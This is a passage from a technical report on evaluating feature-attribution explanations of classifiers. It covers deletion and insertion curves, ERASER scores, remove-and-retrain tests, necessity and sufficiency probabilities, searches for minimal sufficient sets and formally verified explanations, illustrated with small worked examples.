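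area = (1/n) × Σ ½[h(k − 1) + h(k)], summed over k = 1, …, n.

A good ranking should have a small deletion area, because the output falls early, and a large insertion area, because the output rises early. For the cat photograph, the best possible areas are 0.125 for deletion and 0.625 for insertion.

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Output during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
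| C, A, B, D | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| C, D, A, B | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |
| A, C, B, D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| D, A, B, C | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 |

The second ranking puts the wallpaper ahead of both eyes and still has the best deletion area, because once C is removed, removing more regions cannot lower the output further. The third puts an eye ahead of the outline and still has the best insertion area, because "cat" requires both. Each curve adds or removes regions in a single order and covers only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations, so a good area gives little information about regions late in the ranking.

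Redundancy can also make a reasonable map look bad. Suppose a photograph has ten regions. Regions A and B are each enough for the model to assign the label, and the other eight are wallpaper.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, then the wallpaper | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| A, then the wallpaper, then B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| the wallpaper, then A, then B | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The second and third rankings have the same deletion curve, which stays flat until the tenth region is removed. The third ranking is wrong. The second correctly puts a sufficient region first but misses its backup, as integrated gradients does when a network uses only the larger of two inputs. The insertion curve distinguishes these two rankings, but insertion alone would not reveal the missing backup, because the first and second rankings have the same insertion area.

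Real classifiers output graded confidence scores, so more evidence can raise the score even after there is enough to produce the label. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add relevant secondary evidence, while sharper maps do better on deletion. It prefers the deletion test because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas its insertion test starts from a black image.

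Petsiuk and colleagues also used different fillers for the deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, they replaced regions with a constant color, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred photograph, because an oval patch restored to a plain background might look like a balloon.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

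Tests on text use similar measurements. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the snippets that support each answer. Such a snippet is called a *rationale*. To test whether a model relied on a rationale r, they compute two differences:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ.

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class j given the whole text x. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the whole rationale at once, and a higher score is better. Sufficiency measures the effect of keeping only the rationale, and a lower score is better because a fully sufficient rationale scores zero.

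DeYoung and colleagues intend comprehensiveness to measure whether a rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction, which may not be all the relevant ones. For the cat classifier, {A, C} gets the best possible scores, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, even though it omits eye B. If the rule is simply "A or B", the scores are as follows.

| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
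|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| wallpaper | 0 | 1 |

A comprehensiveness score of zero can mean that the highlighted words had no effect or that other words could replace them, and the sufficiency score distinguishes the two cases. DeYoung and colleagues note that human rationales, too, may omit evidence even though they should be sufficient, so they had annotators mark all the evidence for some test sets.

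For a map that scores every token (a word or part of a word), they take the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results:

(1/(|B| + 1)) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x without rₖ)ⱼ], summed over k = 0, …, |B|,

where rₖ contains the tokens up to group k and |B| = 5 is the number of groups. The average for sufficiency has the same form. The table compares LIME with random scores on three of the datasets.

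| Dataset | Average tokens | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 327 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 16 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On the two sets of longer texts, keeping only LIME's selections only slightly lowered the model's confidence, and removing them lowered it by just 0.2 or so. This would be expected if other passages repeated the same evidence. Confidence fell much more in both tests on the short sentence pairs, which have less room for repetition. However, the tasks also differ, and 1% of a 16-token text is less than one token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundancy.

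These scores measure confidence, and a set can keep the label while losing most of the confidence. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a ResNet50 classifies as a washbasin with confidence 0.60. A very small set of pixels is sufficient for the label, but only with confidence 0.04, so its ERASER sufficiency score would be a poor 0.56. A larger set is sufficient with confidence 0.757, which is higher than for the whole photograph, so its score is negative. Removing this larger set also changes the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence took 82% of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the ERASER measures among several that are not equivalent, so anyone who calls a map "faithful" should name the test.

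### Approximately sufficient and necessary sets

In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, published in 2025, Bharti, Yi and Sulam set explicit tolerances for both properties. Let f(∅) be the baseline, the average output when filler replaces the whole input. With the ordinary difference as the measure of distance, a set S is

ε-sufficient if |f(N) − f(S)| ≤ ε, and

ε-necessary if |f(N without S) − f(∅)| ≤ ε.

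Keeping only a sufficient set leaves the output close to the original, and removing a necessary set brings the output close to the baseline. "Necessary" here describes a whole set. For example, the two eyes together are 0-necessary for "cat".

A region can be sufficient without being necessary when another region can produce the same output. Under the rule "A or B", {A} is 0-sufficient, but replacing A with a baseline of 0 leaves the output at 1 because B is still present. Only {A, B} is necessary.

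Bharti and colleagues prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set share at least one region if two conditions hold. First, ε must be less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline. Second, either the sufficient set must stay sufficient or the necessary set must stay necessary, whatever regions are added to it.

Suppose the original output is 0.9, the baseline is 0.1 and ε is 0.2. If the two sets had no region in common, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place. The output would then have to be at least 0.7 because the sufficient set remained and at most 0.3 because the necessary set was gone, which is impossible. The second condition can fail, however. In the ladybug photograph described earlier, adding a few pixels to a sufficient set changed the label to "eft".

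To find one set with both properties, Bharti and colleagues minimize

α|f(N) − f(S)| + (1 − α)|f(N without S) − f(∅)|

over sets of at most τ regions. Setting α to 1 considers only sufficiency, and setting it to 0 considers only necessity. If the minimum is ε, the set is within ε/α of full sufficiency and ε/(1 − α) of full necessity. A minimum of 0.05 at α = 0.5 therefore guarantees 0.10 for both, but at α = 0.9 the guarantee for necessity weakens to 0.50.

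Under "A or B", with room for two regions, the objective's value is 1 − α for {A} and 0 for {A, B}. Any weight on necessity therefore adds B, the backup, which makes the result over-complete as a sufficient explanation because A alone is enough. For the cat classifier, however, {A, C} already has a value of 0, so the second eye can be left out. The objective adds a backup only if the output would otherwise stay above the baseline after the selected regions are removed, so its solution may omit relevant regions.

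In two experiments with ten input features, one on a linear regression and one on an income classifier, the selected features changed steadily as α rose when only three could be selected. When nine could be selected, the selection in the regression changed little until α passed 0.8.

The researchers also used a ResNet18 trained to detect bleeding in brain scans and compared explanations of 20 scans it had classified as positive. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every area. In a scan with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set covered only the left side. Four existing attribution methods, including integrated gradients, often found sufficient sets, but none found small necessary sets.

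Hiding the necessary set in that scan lowered the output to about 0.64, which is also the model's output for the average image. If the decision threshold is 0.5, the scan would still count as positive. Hiding an ε-necessary set can therefore leave the decision unchanged, because the definition compares the output only with the baseline.

Another ResNet18 classified celebrity portraits as smiling or not, with about 94% accuracy. The sufficient set covered only the smile. When the researchers removed that region and used a generative model to redraw it from the rest of the image, the smile consistently came back and the label stayed the same. The necessary set also included dimples and eyes. When they removed and redrew that set, half of the faces had no smile.

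Bharti and colleagues conclude that the sufficient set left out important features. But the generator, a conditional filler, had restored the smile from the cheeks and eyes. The experiment therefore shows redundancy in the data and leaves open whether the model was also redundant.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The tests so far measure how far an output moves for one input. Another approach counts how often a condition and a label occur together over many altered inputs. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define two probabilities for a condition c and a label y:

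PS = P(the label is y, given that c holds)

PN = P(c holds, given that the label is y).

They compare PS to precision and PN to recall. PS is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the label, and PN is the share of cases with the label that meet the condition.

For the cat classifier, suppose A, B and C are each present half of the time, independently. All eight combinations are then equally likely, and three of them give "cat".

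| Condition | PS | PN |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C present | 3/4 | 1 |
| A and C present | 1 | 2/3 |
| B and C present | 1 | 2/3 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1 | 1 |

The pair {A, C} is fully sufficient, but its PN of 2/3 means that a third of the "cat" cases occur without it. This reveals the second eye, which joint removal and preservation both missed. Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, finds the minimal conditions whose PS reaches a chosen threshold, then reports their combined PN. If the combined PN is below 1, some cases with the label meet none of the conditions.

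The size of that gap depends on how the tester alters the inputs. If each region is present 90% of the time, both eyes are usually visible, and {A, C} covers 91% of the "cat" cases. The eye left out of that set then accounts for only 9%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

"Probability of necessity" also has an older meaning, which Watson and colleagues trace to Pearl. It is the chance that removing a cause would have prevented the outcome, given that both occurred. If all combinations are equally likely, this probability is 1/2 for eye A, because two of the "cat" cases contain A and removing it changes the label only in the one without B.

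Pearl's *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the chance that an outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, extend PNS to regions, but they use "region" differently from this report, to mean a set of input values such as a range of incomes. They draw one input from inside the set and another from outside it, and PNS is the probability that the first gets the output of interest and the second doesn't. Because the draws are independent, PNS is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

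For the condition "A and C present", every case inside is "cat" and five of the six cases outside are not, so PNS is 5/6. The condition "C and at least one eye" has a PNS of 1. A set of input values can therefore express the "or" that a heat map can't. But the exact set of inputs with a given label always has a PNS of 1, however complicated it is, so the difficulty is finding a simple description that comes close. Their method uses quadratic boundaries and a small number of selected features.

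On four tabular datasets, the new method reached a PNS between 0.75 and 0.99, compared with 0.25 to 0.51 for LENS. The comparison favors the new method because LENS finds sets of features, which the researchers had to convert into ranges of values. The results also describe a model's behavior over a whole dataset, so they don't show which parts of one input were necessary.

### Removing regions and retraining

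When a removal test lowers a model's accuracy, the cause could be either the lost information or the unfamiliar filler. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) address this by training a new model on the altered images. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average color, and trains the same architecture from scratch. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

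Retraining greatly changes the results of removal tests. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Models trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original model couldn't use it in that form.

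Basic gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores in this test. Two methods that combine maps from noisy copies of each image did much better. But the case of an exact copy shows that a poor ROAR score doesn't prove a map is wrong about the original model.

In the earlier example, the model uses channel A but not its copy, B, so a correct map marks only A. Removing A and retraining produces a new model that uses B and is just as accurate. A map that marked only B would get the same score, because the new model would use A. A map that marked both would get the best score, although it would be wrong about the original model. High accuracy after retraining shows that information remained in the data, but not whether the original model used it.

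Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and they suggest looking for a sudden drop as the test removes more features. They also use an artificial dataset to support retraining. Its 16 features all contain the same random disturbance at different strengths, but only four contain the signal. When they removed the twelve features without the signal first, a model that was not retrained quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the test began removing the informative features. They treat the early loss as an error caused by testing without retraining.

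That interpretation is doubtful. The twelve features are suppressors because they share noise with the informative ones, and a least-squares model will generally use them to cancel that noise. The early loss therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on them. The retrained models could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so ROAR's result that the twelve were dispensable for the task was also correct.

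*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts the test for redundant text. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a correct map might mark only "great", but a model retrained without that word could still learn the sentiment from "liked". The adapted test, Recursive ROAR, computes a new map from each retrained model before removing more words, so once "great" is gone, the next map should mark "liked".

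On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the scores, the recursive test matched the correct removal order, while the ordinary test did not. On a set of long medical records with many redundancies, gradient scores beat random removal only in the recursive test. But because each new map explains a new model, the recursive test can show that an attribution method keeps identifying the inputs successive models use, without showing that the first model could already use other inputs when the highlighted ones were removed.

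The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels in bird photographs without using any attribution method. Retrained models reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% when they formed one random rectangle. Scattered removal leaves neighboring pixels with much the same content, whereas a rectangle removes neighboring pixels together.

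An attribution method can therefore improve its ROAR score just by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues smoothed existing maps in two ways that could not add information about the model, and the scores improved in 150 of 162 comparisons.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies another source of leftover information. Removing the highest-scoring regions first leaves those with large negative scores, which may count against the predicted class but still show part of the object. The paper's alternative test keeps the highest-scoring regions and retrains on those, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. With 90% of the features removed from three small image datasets, integrated gradients did worse than random under ROAR but came first among three gradient methods when the test kept the top features.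 Cai and colleagues expected this ranking from theory and consider it a sign that their test works, so the result isn't independent evidence for either the test or integrated gradients.

Keeping only the highlighted region instead of removing it doesn't solve the problem of the exact copy. A new model can learn the task from B alone, so a map that highlights B still gets a perfect score even though the original model ignored it. Cai and colleagues' faster variant handles this better by freezing the network's hidden layers and retraining only the last layer, which turns their signals into a label. If the hidden layers never responded to B, the new last layer can't recover B's information, and the wrong map fails the test. But if they did respond to B and only the old last layer ignored it, retraining could make the model use B.

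| Test | Question answered | Result for a redundant region | Wrong conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one region | Is it necessary while all the others are present? | No change | The model ignores this region |
| Remove the highlighted set | Can the remaining regions keep the label? | No change if the map left out a backup | The highlighted regions had no effect |
| Keep only the highlighted set | Is the set sufficient? | The label stays with or without the extra copy | The set is minimal, or the only one |
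| Delete in order of score | How soon does the ranking remove enough evidence? | The curve can stay flat until the last copy is gone | A flat curve proves the map wrong |
| Insert in order of score | How soon does the ranking restore enough evidence? | Little or no rise after the first copy | The later copies are irrelevant |
| Remove and retrain | Can a new model learn the task from what remains? | Accuracy survives | The original model used what remains |

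## Finding the minimal sets of regions that suffice

Removal tests can only check a set already chosen. A set can pass these tests and still leave out a substitute for one of its regions, such as the cat's second eye. Finding such substitutes requires searching for the sufficient sets.

### Two lists that determine each other

The cat classifier's rule has two equivalent forms:

(A and C) or (B and C)

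C and (A or B).

The first form lists the minimal sufficient sets, and the second lists the minimal removal sets, {C} and {A, B}. Multiplying out the brackets turns the second form into the first, so either list determines the other.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove this for classifiers in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A minimal sufficient set explains why the classifier made its prediction, and a minimal removal set explains why it didn't make another one. A *hitting set* for a list of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets for the list of all removal sets, and the same holds with the roles swapped. The result builds on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing which parts of a faulty system have failed.

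A set S is sufficient if the model keeps the label when every region outside S is removed. If restoring regions never makes the model lose the label, this happens exactly when the regions outside S don't include a complete removal set. S is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one region from every removal set.

This relationship can also be used to check an explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "reads" if the text is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. This rule has the same form as the cat classifier's, with the new thread and the known author in place of the eyes. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient set. If that were right, changing the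 thread alone would change the prediction. But the tree still predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author, so {short, known author} is a second minimal sufficient set, which the paper omits.

A search can use the same relationship to avoid trying every combination. It keeps a list of the removal sets found so far and tests a smallest set that includes at least one region from each. If that set is sufficient, no smaller sufficient set exists. Otherwise, the regions outside it contain a removal set that isn't on the list yet, and the search adds it. For the cat, the empty set is insufficient, which leads to the removal set {C}. The next candidate, {C}, is also insufficient and leads to {A, B}. The search then tests {A, C}, which is sufficient.

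The numbers of minimal removal sets and minimal sufficient sets can differ greatly. A model that needs one region from each of 20 interchangeable pairs has 20 minimal removal sets but 2²⁰ minimal sufficient sets, more than a million. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) found that the shortest sets of each kind also differ in how hard they are to compute, for a class of models that includes decision trees. Their algorithm lists all the shortest removal sets in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the list, while finding even one shortest sufficient set is hard.

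### What the sets have in common

Suppose again that restoring a region never loses the label. Then the necessary regions are exactly those that appear in every minimal sufficient set. If a region is necessary, the label is lost when only that region is missing, so it is also lost for every smaller set without the region. Every sufficient set must therefore contain the region. If a region isn't necessary, the other regions together are sufficient, and dropping superfluous regions from that set one by one leaves a minimal sufficient set that doesn't contain the region.

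A region is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set. Removing any region from a minimal sufficient set loses the label, so every region in the set is relevant. Conversely, if region i is relevant, some set S is insufficient but becomes sufficient when i is added. Removing superfluous regions from this larger set until none remain leaves a minimal sufficient set. That set must contain i, because otherwise it would be a subset of S, and S would already have been sufficient.

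The cat's two minimal sufficient sets have only the necessary outline in common, and together they cover all three relevant regions.

Both results can fail if restoring a region can make the classifier stop predicting the label. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with whiskers and a collar, and the classifier has learned to associate collars with dogs.

| Regions present | Label |
|---|---|
| Face | cat |
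| Face, whiskers | cat |
| Face, collar | dog |
| Face, whiskers, collar | cat |
| Any set without the face | neither |

The whiskers are necessary, because removing them from the full photograph changes the label to "dog". But the only minimal sufficient set is {face}, which leaves out the whiskers and the collar even though both are relevant. The hitting-set relationship also fails, since {whiskers} is a removal set that {face} doesn't hit. Real networks can behave like this, as shown by the ladybug image whose label changed to "eft" when a few more pixels were restored. Even a complete list of minimal sufficient sets can therefore leave out a region whose removal changes the label, so single regions are worth testing separately.

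### Too many sets to list

If no minimal sufficient set contains another, Sperner's theorem from combinatorics limits how many there can be. With n regions, the maximum is the number of ways to choose half of them, n-choose-n/2 (rounding n/2 down if n is odd). Chockler and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit. A classifier checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green, and the image is entirely green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient set.

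Ten regions allow 252 minimal sufficient sets, and twenty allow 184,756. A 7 × 7 grid allows about 63 trillion, which would take two years to list at a million per second. A long list of sets doesn't mean that the model is complicated, because the classifier's rule can still be stated in one sentence.

Chockler and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, having one minimal sufficient set doesn't make it easier to find another. Practical methods therefore look for only a few sets and usually require that they don't overlap. That requirement shortens the list drastically. On the 7 × 7 grid, the green classifier can have at most two non-overlapping sets of 24 patches.

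However, counting non-overlapping sets can miss redundancy. The cat's two minimal sufficient sets share the outline, so a search for non-overlapping sets finds only one of them, even though neither eye is necessary. If restoring regions never loses the label and two sufficient sets don't overlap, then no region is necessary, because no region belongs to both. But even when no region is necessary, every two sufficient sets may overlap, as they do when any two of three regions are enough.

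### Masking one set and searching for the next

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) introduced a search for non-overlapping sets, which they call *sufficient input subsets*. The search works with any model whose output can be queried. It treats the decision as made when the output reaches a threshold τ, and it replaces each masked feature with that feature's average value in the data. The search has four steps.

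1. Start with the whole input. Try masking each remaining feature, and mask the one whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat until nothing remains, and record the order.
2. Start again from a fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first sufficient set.
3. Mask that set and repeat the first two steps on the remaining features to find the next set.
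4. Stop when the features that are left no longer reach τ together.

Suppose a model adds the scores of five words in a review, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and classifies the review as positive if the total reaches 0.45. The search first masks the words from weakest to strongest. The 0.5 word is enough alone, so it forms the first set. With that word masked, the second round restores the 0.3 word and then a 0.2 word, which total 0.5 and form the second set. The remaining two words total only 0.3, so the search stops.

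Those last two words are still relevant. The leftover 0.2 word could replace the 0.2 word in the second set, and the 0.1 word completes a sufficient set with the two 0.2 words. The search has found two separate reasons for the decision, but not every word that could contribute to one.

The cat classifier shows the same limitation. Masking either eye first has no effect, so the search has to break a tie. If it masks eye A, it ends up with {B, C} as the first set. It stops there because the other eye isn't enough once the outline is masked too. Eye A never appears in the result, and a different tie-break would have left out eye B instead.

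Carter and colleagues work backward from the whole input because features can depend on each other. A search that starts from nothing and adds the most useful region at each step would have no basis for choosing the first region in the cat photograph, where every region adds zero by itself. They also continue masking after the output first falls below τ, because the output can rise again and reveal a smaller set.

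Provably, no single feature can be dropped from any of the sets without losing sufficiency. Dropping several at once may still be possible, since removing one feature may change the model's decision and removing a second may restore it. Masking all the sets together also provably changes the decision, unless the sets cover the entire input. In one beer review full of praise for vanilla, bourbon and maple syrup, the search found three separate sets of words that were each enough for a network to predict a positive rating for aroma.

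The method gives no answer if the average input already reaches the threshold. A diagnostic model that outputs "healthy" by default, for example, would need no evidence from the scan to do so. The search also takes about p²/2 model runs per full backward pass for p features, which is 1,225 for a grid of 49 patches but more than a billion for the individual pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph.

### Beam search on a grid

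Shitole and colleagues reduce the work by searching over the 49 patches of their grid instead of single pixels. They use *beam search*, which keeps only a fixed number of promising candidates at each step. A heat map first ranks the patches, and the top-ranked ones become the starting candidates. The search then makes 15 larger sets from each candidate, each by adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches not already in it. It runs the network on all the new sets, keeps those with the highest confidence, and repeats until the sets it keeps reach 90% of the confidence for the whole image.

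With 15 candidates, one step tests at most 225 sets, whereas the grid has about eight billion possible sets of ten patches. But the search relies on the heat map to choose which patches to try. If a method divides credit among many interchangeable patches, each may rank too low to be tried early, so redundancy can cause the search to miss some of the minimal sufficient sets.

They ran the search on a VGG network with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For 80% of the images, it found a sufficient set of ten or fewer patches, at most about a fifth of the image's area. The top ten patches from either of two heat map methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, were sufficient for only about 50%.

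The number of separate sets per image is less clear because two tables in the paper contradict each other. For the widest search and no overlap, one table gives an average of 1.87 sets per image, with two the most common number. The other shows one set for 79% of images, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%, an average of about 1.2. The few images missing from those percentages can't account for the gap, because they would have to average more than 20 sets each, which would make the spread far larger than the first table reports. The paper's summary of roughly two sets per image follows the first table.

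A later run of the same method supports the second table on the most common number of sets per image. When Chockler and colleagues applied the grid search to 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, again at 90% confidence and without overlap, 70% of the images had one set and the average was 1.5. This makes the claim that most images have at least two non-overlapping sets look doubtful for this search, but it doesn't settle which of the original tables is right because the network was different.

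### Searching without a grid

A fixed grid can cut through a useful region or force the search to include unnecessary pixels around it. Chockler and colleagues' own method, MultEx, avoids this by searching a map of individual pixels. It first estimates each pixel's responsibility for the label, using randomly chosen pieces of the image that it divides into smaller ones. It repeats this with different starting pieces and combines the results.

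MultEx then places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and shows the network only the pixels inside, with a fixed color everywhere else. If the network gives the wrong label, MultEx enlarges the circle. If the label is still wrong after several enlargements, MultEx returns the circle to its original size and moves it toward an area with higher average responsibility. Once the network gives the right label, MultEx starts again from the fixed color and adds back only the circle's pixels, in order of responsibility, until the network gives that label again.

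Using many searchlights produces multiple sets, some of which overlap. MultEx measures the overlap between two sets X and Y as 2|X ∩ Y|/(|X| + |Y|), which is 0 for separate sets and 1 for identical ones. It keeps the largest collection in which no pair's overlap exceeds a chosen limit, and breaks ties by choosing the collection with smaller sets. The whole procedure took about 15 seconds per image.

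The resulting sets are sufficient but may not be minimal. Chockler and colleagues say the same of ReX, the single-explanation tool on which MultEx builds. Extra pixels don't invalidate a count of separate sets, because shrinking two separate sets can't make them overlap. Extra pixels can only leave fewer pixels for further sets, so the counts are lower bounds.

### How the threshold changes the count

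Chockler and colleagues ran MultEx on a ResNet50 under two standards of sufficiency, allowing no overlap between sets. The stricter standard required the original label and at least 90% of the original confidence, while the looser one required only that the original label remain the top prediction. The percentages below are the shares of images with more than one set.

| Photographs | Number | 90% of the confidence | Top label only |
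|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,923 | 48% | 92% |
| Pascal VOC | 1,449 | 36% | 80% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 45% | 84% |

For ImageNet, the average rose from 1.7 sets per image to about 3.4. Both columns use the same network and photographs, so the difference comes entirely from the criterion for deciding whether a set suffices.

Preserving the top label is much easier because the network chooses among 1,000 classes, so a class can rank first with low confidence. In a photograph of a tennis player that the network labels "racket", MultEx found three small sufficient sets with confidences of only 0.23 to 0.25. These sets are interchangeable if the only requirement is the label "racket", but none would suffice for a program that ignores predictions below 0.5.

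The amount of redundancy depends on how a program uses the network's output, so neither column is the true figure. If the program uses only the top label, the right-hand column shows how often its decision has several separate grounds. If it acts only above a certain confidence, that cutoff should be the threshold, and the result may differ from both columns. The 90% standard is relative to the network's confidence in the whole photograph, so when that confidence is 0.3, a part of the photograph needs to reach only 0.27.

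The relative standard can accept a set for which the network predicts a different class, since another class may score higher when the original label's confidence is 0.27. In the grid search, which doesn't require the original label to win, 6% of the ImageNet results at the 90% setting had another class on top. When Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01, the grid search reported more sets than MultEx, but the original label was on top in only 2% of cases and once ranked 831st, so most of the sets were no longer evidence for a decision the network would make.

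One of the three "racket" sets contained only part of the player's shorts and no racket, yet it had the highest confidence of the three. The network may have learned to associate tennis clothes with rackets, or it may have reacted to a scrap of white cloth on a plain background, which is unlike anything in a normal photograph. Covering the racket in the full image and checking whether the label stays the same would help distinguish these explanations.

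### Enough for every value

All of these searches test sufficiency with one filler. The stricter definition that Huang and colleagues use requires the same decision for every possible value of the regions outside S:

f(x_S, z) = f(x) for all z.

In the example with the collar, {face} is enough when filler covers everything else, but it doesn't guarantee "cat", because a collar could appear next to the face. If each region can only be present or absent, the smallest set that guarantees "cat" is {face, whiskers}, which are also exactly the necessary regions. The earlier results hold again because fixing more of the input can't undo a guarantee.

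Proving such a guarantee requires a *verifier*, a program that either proves that no input in a given range changes the decision or finds one that does. The usual search starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves the decision still holds, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the search fixes it again. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that the result depends on the order in which the search tries the features. On the cat photograph, for example, the search keeps whichever eye it tries to free last.

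Redundancy also makes it unsafe to test each feature separately and then free all those that pass, although this would be faster. Each eye would pass on its own, but freeing both would lose the label. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) state as a general result in *FAME* that two features can be irrelevant individually and critical together. Their method calculates an upper limit on how far freeing a whole group of features could shift the model's output, and frees the group only if the decision would stay the same even then.

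Testing many values is a poor substitute for a proof. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples on two credit datasets, the resulting sets were smaller, with about three features instead of four to six. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of these sets on one dataset and 25% on the other, because the samples had missed values that could change the decision.

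Most verified explanations of neural networks also guarantee the decision only if each free feature stays within a small distance ε of its actual value. Boumazouza and colleagues used ε = 0.05 for images of handwritten digits. With such a guarantee, slight changes to the free pixels, even all at once, can't change the label, but covering those pixels still might. If a prediction withstands every change of that size to the whole image, the empty set counts as "sufficient", although the network needs some part of the image to recognize the digit.

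### How far verified explanations had come by 2026

The easiest networks to explain with guarantees are additive models, which process each feature separately and add up the results. The cat rule fits this form if the model outputs "cat" when 2C + A + B is at least 3. With everything present, the total is 4, so it can drop by 1 without changing the output. Each eye can lower the total by 1, and the outline can lower it by 2. Freeing features in order of how much they can lower the total, smallest first, frees one eye and then stops, because freeing another feature could bring the total below 3. The remaining eye and the outline form a smallest possible sufficient set.

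Bassan and colleagues apply this idea to networks, using a verifier to bound the damage each feature can do. Their sets for a breast cancer dataset had 4.0 features on average, while two versions of the one-at-a-time search produced sets with more than 16. The larger sets were also minimal, since no feature could be dropped, so a minimal set can be several times larger than the smallest one if the search makes poor choices early on.

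The problem is much harder when features interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the smallest guaranteed set can be as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. In the worst case, the number of calls to the verifier grows exponentially. Refaeli and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this difficulty.

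The first approach works if the interacting features form small groups that don't affect each other. The search can then treat each group as a unit and still find a smallest set. On nine tabular datasets, with ε = 0.1, this search gave smaller sets on average than both one-at-a-time searches. On the HELOC credit data, it kept 21% of the features, while the one-at-a-time searches kept 55% and 62%.

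The second way is to require a stricter condition than sufficiency. If a feature takes part in two interactions, the method lets it take a different value in each. No real input can have two values for one feature, so the method may keep features that aren't needed. Refaeli and colleagues give a case in which one feature, when allowed to vary, lowers one part of the score and raises another by the same amount. The total never changes sign, but allowing separate values makes a change seem possible. This version was usually faster than the one-at-a-time searches, but it found the smallest sets on average for only four of the nine datasets.

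Networks for images have no such structure, and progress there has come mainly from faster searches. For a network that recognizes traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues found guaranteed sets of 322 pixels on average in 7 seconds. The previous leading method, VeriX+, took 185 seconds and found sets of 338. On a second traffic-sign network, the new method was again faster, but its sets were larger (333 pixels instead of 313). Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

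De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, show what happens on larger networks when the verifier runs out of time. One network for handwritten digits had about 230,000 activations, the units that make verification difficult. With ε = 0.25, the standard search took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. It kept all 452 because the verifier timed out without finding a change that would alter the label, so the sets may be far from minimal.

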